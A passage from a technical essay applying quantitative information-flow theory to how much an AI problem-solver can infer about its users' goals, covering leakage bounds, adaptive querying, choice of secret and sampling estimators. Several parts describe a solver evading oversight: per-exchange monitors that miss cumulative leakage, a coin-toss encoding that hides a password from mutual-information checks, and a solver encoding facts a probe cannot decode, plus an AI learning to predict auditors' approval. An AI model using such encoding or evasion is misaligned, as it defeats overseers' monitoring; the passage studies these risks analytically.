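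*Tight Bounds on Information Leakage from Repeated Independent Runs* (Smith and Smith, 2017) deals with the tightest possible bound. Suppose the solver receives 100 problems from three fields: 50 in optimisation, 30 in differential equations and 20 in number theory. The row most likely to produce these counts has the entries 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and even that row produces them less than 1% of the time. The highest possible probabilities for each of the 5,151 possible sets of counts add up to about 113, so the min-capacity is at most 6.8 bits.

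| Problems from three fields | Bound from counting sequences | Bound from counting totals | Tightest bound for independent problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 bits | 6.0 bits | 3.9 bits |
| 100 | 158 bits | 12.3 bits | 6.8 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,585 bits | 18.9 bits | 10.0 bits |

When users choose the order of their problems for a reason, the order can reveal their goal even if the totals don't. Suppose a battery team and a rocket team both send batches of four problems, each with three differential equations and one optimisation problem. The battery team solves its equations first and then optimises the design. The rocket team optimises a trajectory first and then checks it with the equations. The totals for a full batch are the same for both teams, but a solver with access to the batch boundaries can identify the team from the first problem in a batch.

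A longer sequence of problems can reveal much more through its order. Twenty different problems have 20! orders (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸), so their order can reveal up to 61 bits beyond what the choice of problems reveals. If a user picks the 20 problems from a menu of 1,000, the choice can reveal up to 138 bits.

Mathematical constraints reduce the number of workable orders. Suppose the 20 problems belong to four projects of five problems each, and the problems within each project must be sent in a fixed order. The team can still interleave the projects in about 12 billion ways, so the order can reveal up to 33 bits. If every problem depends on the answer to the one before, only one order is possible, and it adds nothing to what the problems themselves reveal.

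Real research seems closer to this purposeful ordering than to independent draws, because different aims call for different next steps. The 12.3-bit bound is therefore unsafe for a single research project unless the developer hides the order of the queries. Independence is a better approximation when a solver receives isolated questions from many employees of one company who don't work together.

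If the laboratory collected 100 problems and shuffled them before the solver saw any, the solver would learn only the totals. The 12.3-bit bound would then hold however the laboratory had chosen its problems, but the 6.8-bit bound would still require independence.

### A solver that influences the next problem

A solver can affect what people send next without openly questioning them, for example by solving only part of a problem, mentioning a related one or asking for a missing temperature range. Boreale and Pampaloni's model covers this kind of exchange. The observer chooses an action, the system returns an observation, and the observer chooses again. For a solver, the action is its reply and the observation is the user's next message. Each action has its own channel table.

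The observer follows a *strategy*, a rule for choosing each action. An adaptive strategy uses the observations received so far, while a non-adaptive one follows a list of actions fixed in advance. Boreale and Pampaloni proved that, given unlimited time, both kinds can reach the same maximum leakage. Two secrets stay indistinguishable only if they have identical rows in every action's table.

Adapting to the answers therefore doesn't raise the ceiling, but having more replies to choose from can. A solver that only receives field names can't tell battery teams from rocket teams. If it can also ask what temperatures the solution must cover, the answers may distinguish the two, which would raise the ceiling from 1.58 bits to 2.

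The paper illustrates the ceiling with an attacker who has ten hospital records without names and wants to find an acquaintance's record. The attacker can ask for the person's postcode, age and discharge date. With one adaptive two-question strategy, the attacker gains 2.45 bits on average. Asking all three questions in a fixed order yields 2.92 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the record. No strategy can do better, because the records include two pairs of patients, and the patients within each pair match on all three details.

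However, adapting can save a lot of time. In another of the paper's examples, one of many envelopes contains a secret bit, and all the others contain that envelope's number. An observer who adapts needs to open at most two envelopes, while one who has to choose them in advance may need to open nearly all of them.

Boreale and Pampaloni put a limit on this advantage. For any adaptive strategy that takes n steps and uses m different actions, there is a non-adaptive strategy that leaks at least as much in n × m steps by performing each action n times. The results include the observations the adaptive observer would have made, whatever path it took, and their order doesn't matter. A solver with five stock replies could therefore learn at least as much from a fixed list of 50 replies as from any ten-round adaptive strategy.

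The limit is weak when there are many possible actions. Terauchi and Antonopoulos, in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, describe a login program that checks a password one bit at a time and stops at the first mistake. Its running time reveals how many leading bits are correct, so an attacker can correct the guess bit by bit and find a 20-bit password in about 20 attempts. But there are over a million possible guesses, so the theorem would allow a non-adaptive attack to take up to that many times as long. A solver that writes free text has far more possible replies.

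A solver that chooses its questions can also exceed the limit that comes from counting totals. If it watches 20 independent yes-or-no observations, it learns only how many were "yes", which gives it at most log₂21, or about 4.4 bits. If it chooses 20 different yes-or-no questions, it knows which answer belongs to which question and can learn all 20 bits. Terauchi and Antonopoulos show this with a program that has only two possible running times but reveals whichever digit of the secret the attacker asks about. The attack works with a fixed list of questions, so preventing the solver from adapting wouldn't stop it.

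Long secrets are easiest to extract when an observer can test one part at a time. *On Aggregation of Information in Timing Attacks* (Rakotonirina and Köpf) shows that the effort an attack requires can then fall from exponential to linear in the number of parts. Suppose a goal has ten features, such as an industry and a deadline, each with four possible values. There are over a million combinations, but a solver that can ask about each feature separately needs only ten questions.

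To find the most that any strategy can leak in a fixed number of steps, the analyst works backwards from the last step. Let p be the observer's current beliefs and L(p, n) the highest average leakage possible in the n steps that remain. Then

L(p, n) = max_a [ I_a(p) + Σ_y p_a(y) L(p_ay, n − 1) ].

Here I_a(p) is the immediate leakage from action a, p_a(y) is the probability that the action produces observation y, and p_ay represents the observer's beliefs after that observation. This is a *Bellman equation*, a standard tool for planning a series of decisions. It adds an action's immediate leakage to the value of the position the action leads to.

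What a query lets the observer learn later can matter far more than what it leaks immediately. Opening one of 1,000 envelopes raises the chance of guessing the secret bit from 50% to only 50.05%, but it lets the observer find the bit in the next step. A monitor that checked each exchange separately for leakage about the bit would detect almost none in the first exchange.

The computation needed to solve the equation grows quickly with the number of rounds. With five possible replies and three possible fields in each round, there are 577 billion possible histories after ten rounds. Boreale and Pampaloni also proved that when a formula rather than a table describes the system, even deciding whether a single action can leak anything is NP-hard.

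### Users who remember and change their minds

Boreale and Pampaloni assume that the system has no memory, meaning that once the secret and the observer's action are fixed, each observation is independent of the earlier ones. This suits a database that answers the same question the same way every time, but the problems people send to a solver depend on what has already happened. Someone who has received a solution has little reason to resend the problem. A team builds on earlier answers, drops approaches that failed, and may become guarded if the solver's questions seem odd.

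The argument for the fixed list of 50 replies fails when there is memory, because sending the same reply ten times no longer produces ten independent observations. Memory can also raise the maximum leakage. The battery and rocket teams that worked in batches had identical totals but could be told apart by what they did next. An analyst can treat a whole session as one observation, and the theorems then apply if separate sessions are independent. However, nobody knows the probabilities needed for a table of whole sessions.

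Alvim, Andrés and Palamidessi (2012) studied systems in which secrets and observations alternate. Boreale and Pampaloni describe this model as a channel with feedback, in which each new secret can depend on all earlier secrets and observations. Feedback makes ordinary mutual information hard to interpret. Suppose a solver tosses a coin to choose which of two research directions to suggest, and the laboratory follows the suggestion. The mutual information between the suggestion and the laboratory's direction is 1 bit, although the solver has learned nothing about what the laboratory originally wanted.

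*Directed information* deals with this by measuring influence in one direction. At each step, it counts only what the new observation reveals about the user's aims so far, given everything the solver has already seen. Directed information is zero in the coin example. A solver that can persuade people may know their goals very well even when directed information is low.

Goals also change for reasons unrelated to the solver. Mardziel and colleagues (2014) extended g-leakage to secrets that change over time, and also calculated the leakage by working backwards from the last step. Old evidence becomes less useful as the secret changes. Suppose the solver knows the laboratory's purpose for certain today, and each month the laboratory has a 10% chance of switching to one of the other three purposes at random. If no more problems arrive, the solver's best guess is 90% likely to be right after one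 month and 38% likely after a year.

A solver can learn about the laboratory's past purposes as well as its current one. The current purpose never contains more than 2 bits of information, but uncertainty about the full history grows by 0.63 bits a month, or about 7.5 bits a year. A solver that keeps receiving revealing problems could learn all of that history. A developer therefore has to decide whether to protect only users' current goals or their whole history of goals.

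### Adding up the parts

The full table for 100 problems from three fields would have 3¹⁰⁰ columns. In *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016) bound a system's multiplicative g-leakage using the leakage of its parts, which avoids the need to build the full table. They assume the parts are independent once the secrets are fixed.

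Kawamoto and colleagues give lower and upper bounds on the combined leakage when each part has its own secret, as when two laboratories use the same solver. The bounds depend on how the two secrets are correlated and how the gain from a pair of guesses relates to the gain from each. If the secrets are independent and the gain from a pair is the product of the separate gains, the combined leakage is exactly the sum of the two leakages.

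One paper gives an upper bound on the g-leakage when all the parts of a system share one secret, as when a laboratory sends several problems. It tests its methods on Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it among other users. In a network of moving devices, routes often break and the sender has to run the protocol again, which leaks more about the same sender each time.

Adding up the min-entropy leakage of each problem doesn't give a safe bound on the total. With codebreaking removed from the table, any stream of up to five problems has a min-entropy leakage of zero for the solver that starts 80% sure of the vaccine. But after six differential equations in a row, the battery becomes a better guess than the vaccine, and over an unlimited stream the solver's chance of being right rises from 80% to 90%. A monitor that added up the leakage of each problem under the original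 prior would report zero throughout.

Adding min-capacities gives a safe upper bound. For two independent problems, no entry in the combined table can exceed the product of the two column maxima. The combined maxima therefore add up to at most the product of the two original sums, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. The bound is loose for repeated problems. The laboratory's 1 bit per problem adds up to 100 bits after 100 problems, although the actual min-capacity never exceeds 1.58 bits.

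With k possible messages at each step, n steps leak at most n log₂k bits. This counting bound holds whatever strategy the solver follows, even when users have memory, deliberately order their problems, or respond to the solver's influence.

Suppose a solver starts with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a fact about a user, and the developer wants to keep that chance at or below one in a thousand. The whole stream of queries may then multiply the chance by at most 1,000. If users can send only the names of three fields, the number of names they can safely send depends on what else the developer can assume or enforce.

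| Condition | Names allowed | Largest possible increase in the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Users may choose in any way, and the solver may influence them | 6 | 3⁶ = 729 times |
| The solver receives one shuffled batch, of a size fixed in advance | 43 | 990 times |
| Users choose independently given their goal, and the fact affects only the goal | 960 | just under 1,000 times |

A research team that needs one answer before it can decide what to ask next can't wait for a batch, and its choices aren't independent. Unless the developer knows more about how the team works, it can guarantee the limit for only six names.

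## Treating human goals as a random secret

The theorems in the previous sections assume that the secret is a random variable, with a list of possible values and a probability for each. A randomly generated password fits this description exactly, but human goals fit it less well because a developer has to decide what counts as a goal, how finely to divide the possibilities and where the probabilities come from. Each decision changes the number of bits.

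### Choosing the secret

Suppose an engineer asks the solver how heat spreads through a stack of thin plates. "What the user wants" could mean several things, and the solver might learn about any of them.

| Possible secret | What the solver might infer | How it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the task | The engineer wants to stop a battery overheating | From problem to problem |
| Project behind the task | The battery is for an electric ambulance | From project to project |
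| The user's lasting values | The engineer would give up range for safety | From person to person |
| Facts about people in general | People trust answers that come with a confident explanation | Not at all |

Kumar and Garrabrant's arguments for keeping an AI ignorant of people mostly concern values and facts about people in general, because these help an AI predict what its auditors will approve. The laboratory example measures only leakage about a task's purpose, so a solver with a low figure could still be learning a lot about how to please people. The cascade bound would cover values too if they affected the problem only through the task's purpose, but they also affect how people phrase a problem and how much detail they ask for.

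Even if the developer settles on the purpose of the task, the figures depend on how finely the list divides that purpose. In the table below, the laboratory always sends one problem from its usual channel, its four purposes are equally likely, and dividing them more finely doesn't affect which problem it sends.

| How the analyst divides the purposes | Shannon entropy before | Shannon leakage | Min-entropy leakage |
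|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian or military | 1 bit | 0.22 bits | 0.46 bits |
| Vaccine, engineering or codebreaking | 1.5 bits | 0.62 bits | 0.46 bits |
| The original four | 2 bits | 0.62 bits | 1 bit |
| The four, with codebreaking split into 1,000 targets | 4.49 bits | 0.62 bits | 0.32 bits |
| The four, each split into 1,000 projects | 11.97 bits | 0.62 bits | 1 bit |

Shannon leakage stays the same when the analyst splits a purpose in ways that don't affect the problem, but falls when the analyst merges purposes that do affect it, such as the rocket and codebreaking. Min-entropy leakage can fall in either case. Splitting codebreaking into 1,000 targets cuts min-entropy leakage by two-thirds, because a number theory problem no longer reveals the whole secret. The solver still learns that the laboratory is breaking codes, but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing the target.

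Percentages are even easier to distort. One problem removes 31% of the uncertainty about the original four purposes but only 5% of the uncertainty about the 4,000 projects, although the solver has learned the same thing. Goals that involve a number can be specified ever more finely, and each extra decimal place in a target cost can add another 3.3 bits of initial uncertainty. A leakage figure therefore means little without the list of possible secrets used to calculate it, and that list should separate goals that would lead the solver to act differently.

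### There is only one humanity

Facts about people in general raise a harder problem. In a 2021 post, *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Paul Christiano discussed hiding such facts from an AI trained to answer questions honestly. The AI might instead learn to predict what a human would say, which could earn the same reward in training. Knowing little about humans would make that prediction harder.

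A comment under the post suggested looking at designs in which an AI "forgets" a fact however often people tell it. It linked to *Policy restrictions and secret keeping AI*, which describes an AI whose actions must have no mutual information with a chosen secret. If the secret is a password, the AI can't use it even after watching someone type it. Choosing human psychology as the secret should prevent the AI from brainwashing anyone.

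Probably the strongest objection to measuring this kind of leakage appears in a reply in the same discussion. Mutual information requires a variable that could have had a different value. Developers have no such variable for "what humans are like", because they can't repeat the whole training process in worlds where humans are different.

The objection follows from the definition, because a secret with only one possible value has zero entropy before the solver sees anything, and no observation can reduce it further. Even if a user pasted an entire psychology textbook into a query, the Shannon leakage about human psychology would be 0 bits.

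An analyst could get a positive number by inventing other ways humans might have been and giving each a probability, but the number would then depend on what the analyst invented. *Policy restrictions and secret keeping AI* gives an example in which the secret is a three-digit door code, and a burglar tries every code from 0 to 500 in order, then gives up. If the analyst's prior includes only this kind of burglar, an observer learns from a successful break-in that the code is 500 or lower, which is almost exactly 1 bit. If the analyst adds an equally likely burglar who starts at 999 and works down to 501, an observer who doesn't know which burglar came learns nothing about the code from a break-in, so the leakage falls to 0.

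The reply under Christiano's post also discussed a test that doesn't use probabilities. Developers would train a second model to extract facts about humans from the solver's internal states, and train the solver until the second model failed. But if the second model already has those facts, it can answer correctly even when the solver's states don't contain them. If developers prevent this by limiting the second model's training or computing power, the solver may be able to encode the facts in a form the second model can't decode.

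Christiano worries more broadly that hiding facts from an AI is security through obscurity. In computer security, this means relying on attackers not to find out how a system works. Such secrecy is a poor basis for safety when the facts are fixed and the AI keeps getting more capable. Like Kumar and Garrabrant, Christiano expects some leakage to be inevitable. A moderate amount might be harmless, but it would leave Christiano "quite uncomfortable".

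Unlike human psychology, a cryptographic key can be chosen at random and replaced if it leaks. The random choice also makes keys easy to analyze with information theory, because a key really could have had a different value.

Hiding information defeats the particular arguments in two earlier posts for why honest answering is hard to train. For now, Christiano prefers methods that would work even if the AI understood people well, but would consider returning to hiding information if other approaches failed.

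### Where variation could come from

The objection is much weaker when the secret is the purpose of a task or the project behind it. Users have different projects, so the probabilities can describe how common each project is among them. A developer can estimate those frequencies by collecting labelled samples.

Lasting values are partly shared and partly individual. Suppose a user's values consist of 100 yes-or-no attitudes, of which 90 are the same for everyone and 10 vary between people like independent coin tosses. Measured by variation between users, a session that reveals all 100 leaks 10 bits, though a solver that began with no idea about any of them would have learned 100 bits. This measure leaves out the shared attitudes, which may be more useful than the individual ones for manipulating people in general.

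Simulation could supply some of the missing variation. In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Adam Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, suggests that developers should evaluate not just the finished model but also the process that trains it, by running that process in many simulated environments. A developer could apply the same approach to human psychology by inventing several populations with different psychologies, training a solver on problems from each, and testing whether the solver's behaviour or internal states reveal which population it served.

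This gives a genuine random variable, but testing it takes many complete training runs. With eight equally likely populations, the test can't detect more than 3 bits of leakage, and even 1,000 runs could reveal at most 10 bits. The result would also apply only to the invented populations. If a language model trained on human text played the users, the populations would probably share many human habits that nobody thought to vary.

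Description length avoids the need for variation altogether. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Write K(x) for the complexity of a complete description of human psychology, and K(x|y) for the length of the shortest program that prints the same description when it can also read the queries y. The difference,

K(x) − K(x|y),

is the amount of information that the queries contain about this one fixed description. The pasted textbook would now count for a great deal.

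No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Its value also depends on the programming language, up to a constant that could be larger than a leak of a few bits. File compression gives an upper limit on each of the two lengths, but the difference between these limits may be larger or smaller than the true difference.

A more practical version uses the solver's own beliefs instead of the shortest program. If the solver gives the truth a probability of q, the best code for those beliefs needs log₂(1/q) bits to state it. Suppose the solver initially gives the correct account of how people judge risk a probability of 1/1,000, and a stream of queries raises this to 1/10. The number of bits needed to state the truth falls from about 10 to about 3.3, so the solver has gained about 6.6 bits. The calculation requires a list of accounts the solver might believe and a way to find out how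 strongly it believes each one, but it doesn't require other versions of humanity.

Clarkson, Myers and Schneider had already proposed this kind of measure for computer security, as Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone (2016) explain in *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information*. Their measure is how much closer an observer's beliefs get to the truth. This seems the most promising of the replies for a single fixed fact about people, although the difficulty then becomes measuring what the solver believes.

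### Low leakage is not ignorance

The calculations in earlier sections used one prior to describe both how often each secret occurs and what the solver believes. For a real solver, these can be very different, and neither has to match what the developer believes.

A solver trained on human text may already know most of the secret. Min-capacity doesn't show this prior knowledge, and Shannon leakage can make it look like an advantage. Suppose a query has two possible purposes and the solver is 99.9% sure of the right one, with good reason. Its remaining uncertainty is 0.011 bits, so no query can leak more than that on average. A solver with no idea which purpose is right could gain a full bit from the same query. A developer who chose the solver with the lower Shannon leakage would therefore pick the one that already knows more about its users.

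Someone with the right background knowledge can also learn a secret from a message that reveals nothing about it by itself. *Policy restrictions and secret keeping AI* describes a trick for passing on a password. The AI watches a public coin toss for each binary digit of the password, inverts the digits whose coins land heads, and writes down the result. The result looks random and has no mutual information with the password, but anyone who saw the coin tosses can recover the password. A solver's background knowledge can serve the same purpose as the coin tosses, so the analyst has to measure the leakage given everything the solver already knows.

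### When the solver's beliefs are wrong

A solver's beliefs about its users may also be mistaken. *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow* (Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi, 2010) points out that an observer's information may be out of date, or that people may have lied. Capacity removes the need to know the prior only if the observer's beliefs match the real frequencies.

Their solution is *belief-vulnerability*. The observer guesses whichever value it believes is most likely, and the analyst scores the guess using the real frequencies. If several values tie, the observer picks one at random. Belief leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which an observation raises this score.

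The 2016 paper gives an example with four possible secrets and three possible outputs. The last three columns of the table are the channel.

| Secret | Real frequency | Observer's belief | Output 0 | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 1% | 97% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 49% | 1% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Before seeing an output, the observer guesses secret 1 and is right 1% of the time. Afterwards, it still guesses 1 if it sees output 0, but switches to 3 after output 1 and to 2 after output 2. Its average chance of being right is now

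0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.99 ≈ 0.505.

The chance has risen about fiftyfold, which is a belief leakage of 5.7 bits, even though the secret can hold only 2. Most of that leakage comes from correcting the observer's mistake. An observer who knew the real frequencies would go from 49% to 98%, a leakage of just 1 bit, and would end with a much better guess than the first observer.

This also affects the earlier bounds. The column maxima of this channel add up to 2.99, so its min-capacity is 1.58 bits, far below the mistaken observer's 5.7 bits. The bound can still limit the mistaken observer's final chance of success, because Hamadou and colleagues prove that an observer with mistaken beliefs never guesses better, on average, than one who knows the real frequencies. A developer can therefore calculate the limit by multiplying the well-informed observer's starting chance by the sum of the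 column maxima. Using the mistaken observer's starting chance of 1% instead would give a limit of about 3%, when that observer's final chance is actually 50.5%.

Reading a problem can also make a mistaken solver worse at guessing. Suppose 90% of the users are vaccine teams and 10% are battery teams, but the solver thinks the split is 55% to 45%. It starts by guessing the vaccine and is right 90% of the time. Battery teams send differential equations more often than vaccine teams do, so the solver switches its guess to the battery when it receives one. That switch is usually a mistake, because battery teams are rarer than it thinks. Using the laboratory's table, its average chance of being right falls to

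0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.525.

The belief leakage is −0.78 bits. The 2016 paper includes a theorem that belief leakage is never negative, but this example satisfies the paper's definitions and is a counterexample. It would be a mistake for a monitor to report negative leakage as reassuring, because the solver could become dangerous again as soon as it learned how common battery teams are.

Beliefs must also give the true value a probability above zero, because under Bayes' rule a value that starts at zero stays at zero. Hamadou and colleagues ensure this by giving every value a minimum probability, which is 1% in the example above. This doesn't work for a solver that has never encountered the idea of a vaccine, because it has no entry for "vaccine" that could receive the 1%.

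### Usage records as a prior

For purposes that vary between users, developers of deployed chatbots have published figures that could make the prior concrete. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* divides messages by what the user is trying to do. About 49% ask for information or advice, 40% ask ChatGPT to do a task such as drafting text, and 11% are expressive messages, such as personal reflection or play. The Shannon entropy is

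0.49 × log₂(1/0.49) + 0.40 × log₂(1/0.40) + 0.11 × log₂(1/0.11) = 1.38 bits.

The min-entropy is log₂(1/0.49), or 1.03 bits.

Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) divides conversations with its Claude chatbot into work, personal use and coursework. The table compares the report's figures with OpenAI's.

| Service and division | Shares | Shannon entropy | Min-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
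| ChatGPT: non-work, work | 70%, 30% | 0.88 bits | 0.51 bits |
| ChatGPT: asking, doing, expressing | 49%, 40%, 11% | 1.38 bits | 1.03 bits |
| Claude, November 2025: work, personal, coursework | 46%, 35%, 19% | 1.50 bits | 1.12 bits |
| Claude, February 2026: work, personal, coursework | 46%, 42%, 12% | 1.41 bits | 1.12 bits |

The two ChatGPT rows describe the same service, so the difference between them comes entirely from how OpenAI sorted the messages. Finer categories would give a much higher entropy. For example, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time of the study, and if each had a different, equally likely goal, the entropy would be about 29 bits.

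The frequencies also change over time. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the ChatGPT study carried out with OpenAI, reports that non-work messages grew from 53% of the total to more than 70%. Between the two Claude samples, personal use grew and coursework shrank. This lowered the Shannon entropy but did not change the min-entropy, because work remained the largest category at 46%.

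Some changes are much faster, happening over days or hours. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and on April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A solver with access to the date and time could therefore start each session with a better prior over the user's goals.

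The June report also sorts conversations into more than 30 categories by what Claude produces. Explanations are the most common at 17%, which gives a min-entropy of 2.6 bits. Calculating the Shannon entropy would require the shares of all the other categories.

None of these figures can be used directly as a prior for a technical solver. Automated classifiers assign the categories by reading the messages, so a solver that reads the same messages can usually work out the category. The project behind a message is harder to infer, but the published figures don't record it. The figures also cover different users from a technical solver's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports on a November 2026 study of 207,049 sessions of research use, in which data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions. Those users are probably closer to a technical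 solver's, but knowing that they analyze data doesn't identify their goals, because a vaccine team and a weapons team both do it.

Rare goals are the hardest to measure. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is part of a plan to build a weapon. Giving that goal its own category would add less than 0.0002 bits to the Shannon entropy and almost nothing to the min-entropy. OpenAI's sample of 1.5 million conversations would contain about 15 such cases, which could be counted only if the classifier recognised them.

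## Estimating leakage from samples

Nobody can write down the table for free text, but a developer can collect problems from people whose goals are known and use them to estimate the leakage. Such estimates can prove that a query stream leaks, but they can rarely rule leakage out.

### Counting frequencies

The simplest method is to fill in the table by counting. The battery and rocket teams have identical rows in the laboratory's table, so no problem reveals which of the two sent it. Suppose a developer who doesn't know this collects 20 problems from each team. On average, 5 of each team's 20 would be optimisation problems, but by chance the battery team sends 4 and the rocket team sends 7.

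The estimated rows are now 20% and 80% for the battery, and 35% and 65% for the rocket. If the teams are equally likely, this table gives a Shannon leakage of 0.02 bits and a min-entropy leakage of 0.2 bits, though both should be zero. The min-entropy figure corresponds to a rise in the chance of guessing the team correctly from 50% to 57.5%.

Counting errs upwards on average because any accidental difference between two rows looks like leakage. Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha (2010), in *Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage*, worked out the size of the error for Shannon leakage. With I secrets, J possible observations and n samples, the estimate is too high by about

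(I − 1)(J − 1) / 2n nats,

where a nat is 1.44 bits. For two teams, two fields and 40 problems, that is 1/80 of a nat, or 0.018 bits, which is nearly all of the apparent leak.

Their method subtracts this error and then tests whether the original estimate is larger than chance would explain. If nothing leaks, 2n times the estimate in nats follows a chi-squared distribution with (I − 1)(J − 1) degrees of freedom. The result for the two teams is 1.14, which is below the 3.84 that a leak-free system would exceed one time in twenty, so the 40 problems provide no evidence of a leak.

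Chatzikokolakis and his co-authors tried the method on Mixminion, a system that forwards batches of emails in a new order so that an observer can't match senders with recipients. They sent three messages through it in each of the six possible orders and recorded the output order. After 1,000 runs, the estimated capacity was 0.023 bits, but a leak-free system could easily have produced an estimate as high as 0.0355. They then ran 10,000 tests, also recording the size and number of data packets, and saw 436 different observations. The corrected estimate was 0.025 bits, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.041.

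To ensure an accurate estimate, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues advise taking far more samples than the number of secrets multiplied by the number of observations. For four purposes and a query of one token from a vocabulary of 50,000, that means far more than 200,000 samples. Counting doesn't work for longer queries. If no two users ever write the same text, each text in the sample occurs with only one purpose, so the estimate would be that all the information leaks, even if the purposes had no effect on the texts.

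### Learning from similar observations

Testing on new data prevents this mistake. The developer uses some of the examples to train a *decoder*, a program that guesses the secret from the observation, and measures how often it is wrong on the rest. A decoder that only counts has the opposite problem, because it has no basis for a guess on a text that wasn't in its training examples, so the decoder has to learn from similar texts.

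*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) estimates leakage with a simple method, nearest-neighbour classification. The basic classifier guesses the secret that produced the most similar observation in its training data. A variant takes a vote among several neighbours and uses more neighbours as the data grow. With unlimited data, and under mild conditions on the channel, the variant's error rate approaches the lowest rate any observer could achieve. That lowest rate is 1 minus the posterior vulnerability, so the classifier's error can be used to estimate min-entropy leakage. The F-BLEAU tool runs both classifiers alongside counting and keeps whichever converges fastest.

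The table gives the number of samples each method needed to come within a 5% tolerance of the true error on three artificial systems, each with 10,000 possible outputs.

| Test system | Counting | Nearest neighbour | Vote among neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 secrets, light noise | 35,016 | 333 | 458 |
| 100 secrets, heavy noise | 152,904 | 152,698 | 68,058 |
| 2 secrets that alternate from each output to the next | 22,908 | 29,863 | 62,325 |

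Nearest-neighbour methods help when similar outputs tend to come from the same secret. Cherubin and colleagues built the alternating system to defeat these methods by making the closest outputs always come from the other secret. Either pattern could occur in query streams. Two vaccine teams may well phrase their problems alike, but teams with different goals could also send similar problems, because the equation for heat spreading through a battery is almost the same as the one for heat spreading through the wall of a vaccine freezer. The developer also has to decide what makes two texts similar.

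In a test on real location data from the social network Gowalla, the secret was which of 400 city squares a user was in, and the observation was a noisy position on a grid of 115,600 cells. With the heaviest noise, the true min-entropy leakage was 1.99 bits. LeakiEst, an older tool that relies on counting, estimated 2.59 bits, and F-BLEAU estimated 1.86. LeakiEst's estimate was too high because it counted coincidences in the samples as leakage, while F-BLEAU's was too low because an imperfect classifier makes more errors than the best possible observer.

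No method is guaranteed to get close to the truth after a given number of samples on every channel. Cherubin and colleagues derive this from the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that, averaged over all possible channels, every learning method, including random guessing, does equally well on observations it hasn't seen. An estimate that has levelled off may therefore still be far from the truth. On the alternating system, the vote among neighbours did worse than random guessing for a while, even as the amount of data grew.

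F-BLEAU doesn't provide confidence intervals, and its results on European passports show why they matter. An attacker could track some of these passports by their chips' response times, and researchers tried to fix this by padding the times. On two of the padded datasets, leakiEst found no evidence of a leak, but F-BLEAU's classifiers recognised the right passport 51% and 54% of the time, where chance was 50%. Cherubin and colleagues take both results as showing that an attack exists. But each dataset had only about 1,000 examples, so the standard error is at least 1.6 percentage points. The 54% is more convincing than the 51%, which could easily be luck.

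The same classifiers can estimate g-leakage if the developer relabels the data with actions instead of secrets. The developer copies each example and labels the copies with actions, so that the number of copies for each action is proportional to its payoff. For the solver that gets half credit for confusing the battery and the rocket, every battery problem becomes two copies labelled "battery" and one labelled "rocket", while every vaccine problem becomes two copies labelled "vaccine". The most accurate classifier for these labels picks the action with the highest expected gain. Its accuracy in this example is 47.5%, and multiplying that by the average total payoff per example, 1.25, gives the expected gain of 0.594 calculated earlier. If any payoffs are negative, the developer must first shift them so that none are.

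### Certifying 20 bits

Testing a decoder gives a lower bound on leakage but no upper bound. If a decoder correctly identifies the goals of 45% of new users, the best possible decoder must do at least as well, so the true vulnerability is at least 45%, give or take sampling error. If the decoder fails, a better one might still succeed, and the solver itself may infer goals better than any decoder the developer trains.

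Even lower bounds have limits when the leakage is large. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered methods that turn N samples into a lower bound on Shannon leakage and guarantee that, whatever the distribution, the bound is correct 99% of the time. They proved that, with at least 50 samples, such a method will report no more than

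2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time. The proof relies on the fact that N samples can't distinguish a variable with an enormous number of rare values from one with a few times N² values, because in both cases the sample will probably contain no rare value twice. The smaller variable holds only about 2 ln N nats, so a safe method can't claim much more than that.

For a 20-bit goal, or 13.9 nats, this formula rules out a certificate only when there are fewer than about 85 samples. The formula is more restrictive for larger quantities. With a million samples, one could certify at most 47 bits, and certifying 1,000 bits would take about 10¹⁴⁹ samples.

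A stricter limit applies to methods that compare real pairs of goal and stream with randomly shuffled pairs. According to *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019), a reliable lower bound on the difference between two sampled distributions can't exceed ln N nats (log₂N bits), where N is the number of samples. Certifying 20 bits would therefore take 2²⁰ samples, or about a million. McAllester and Stratos tested a popular method of this type on 128 samples at a time. Its estimate was 4.85 nats, the maximum possible with 128 samples (ln 128), when the true figure was 106.

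Both limits assume that the developer knows nothing about the distribution. In a planned test, the developer can draw each goal at random from a list of 2²⁰, and then knows that the initial uncertainty is exactly 20 bits. All that remains is to find out how much uncertainty a decoder can remove. If the decoder gives the true goal a probability of q, its score is log₂(1/q), and its average score is never below the true remaining Shannon uncertainty. Averages are easy to estimate from samples as long as no single score can be huge. The developer can ensure this by mixing the decoder's probabilities with a 1% share spread evenly over all the goals, which keeps every score below 26.7 bits. A standard formula then gives the margin of error for 1,000 test sessions at 95% confidence:

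26.6 × √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 1.1 bits.

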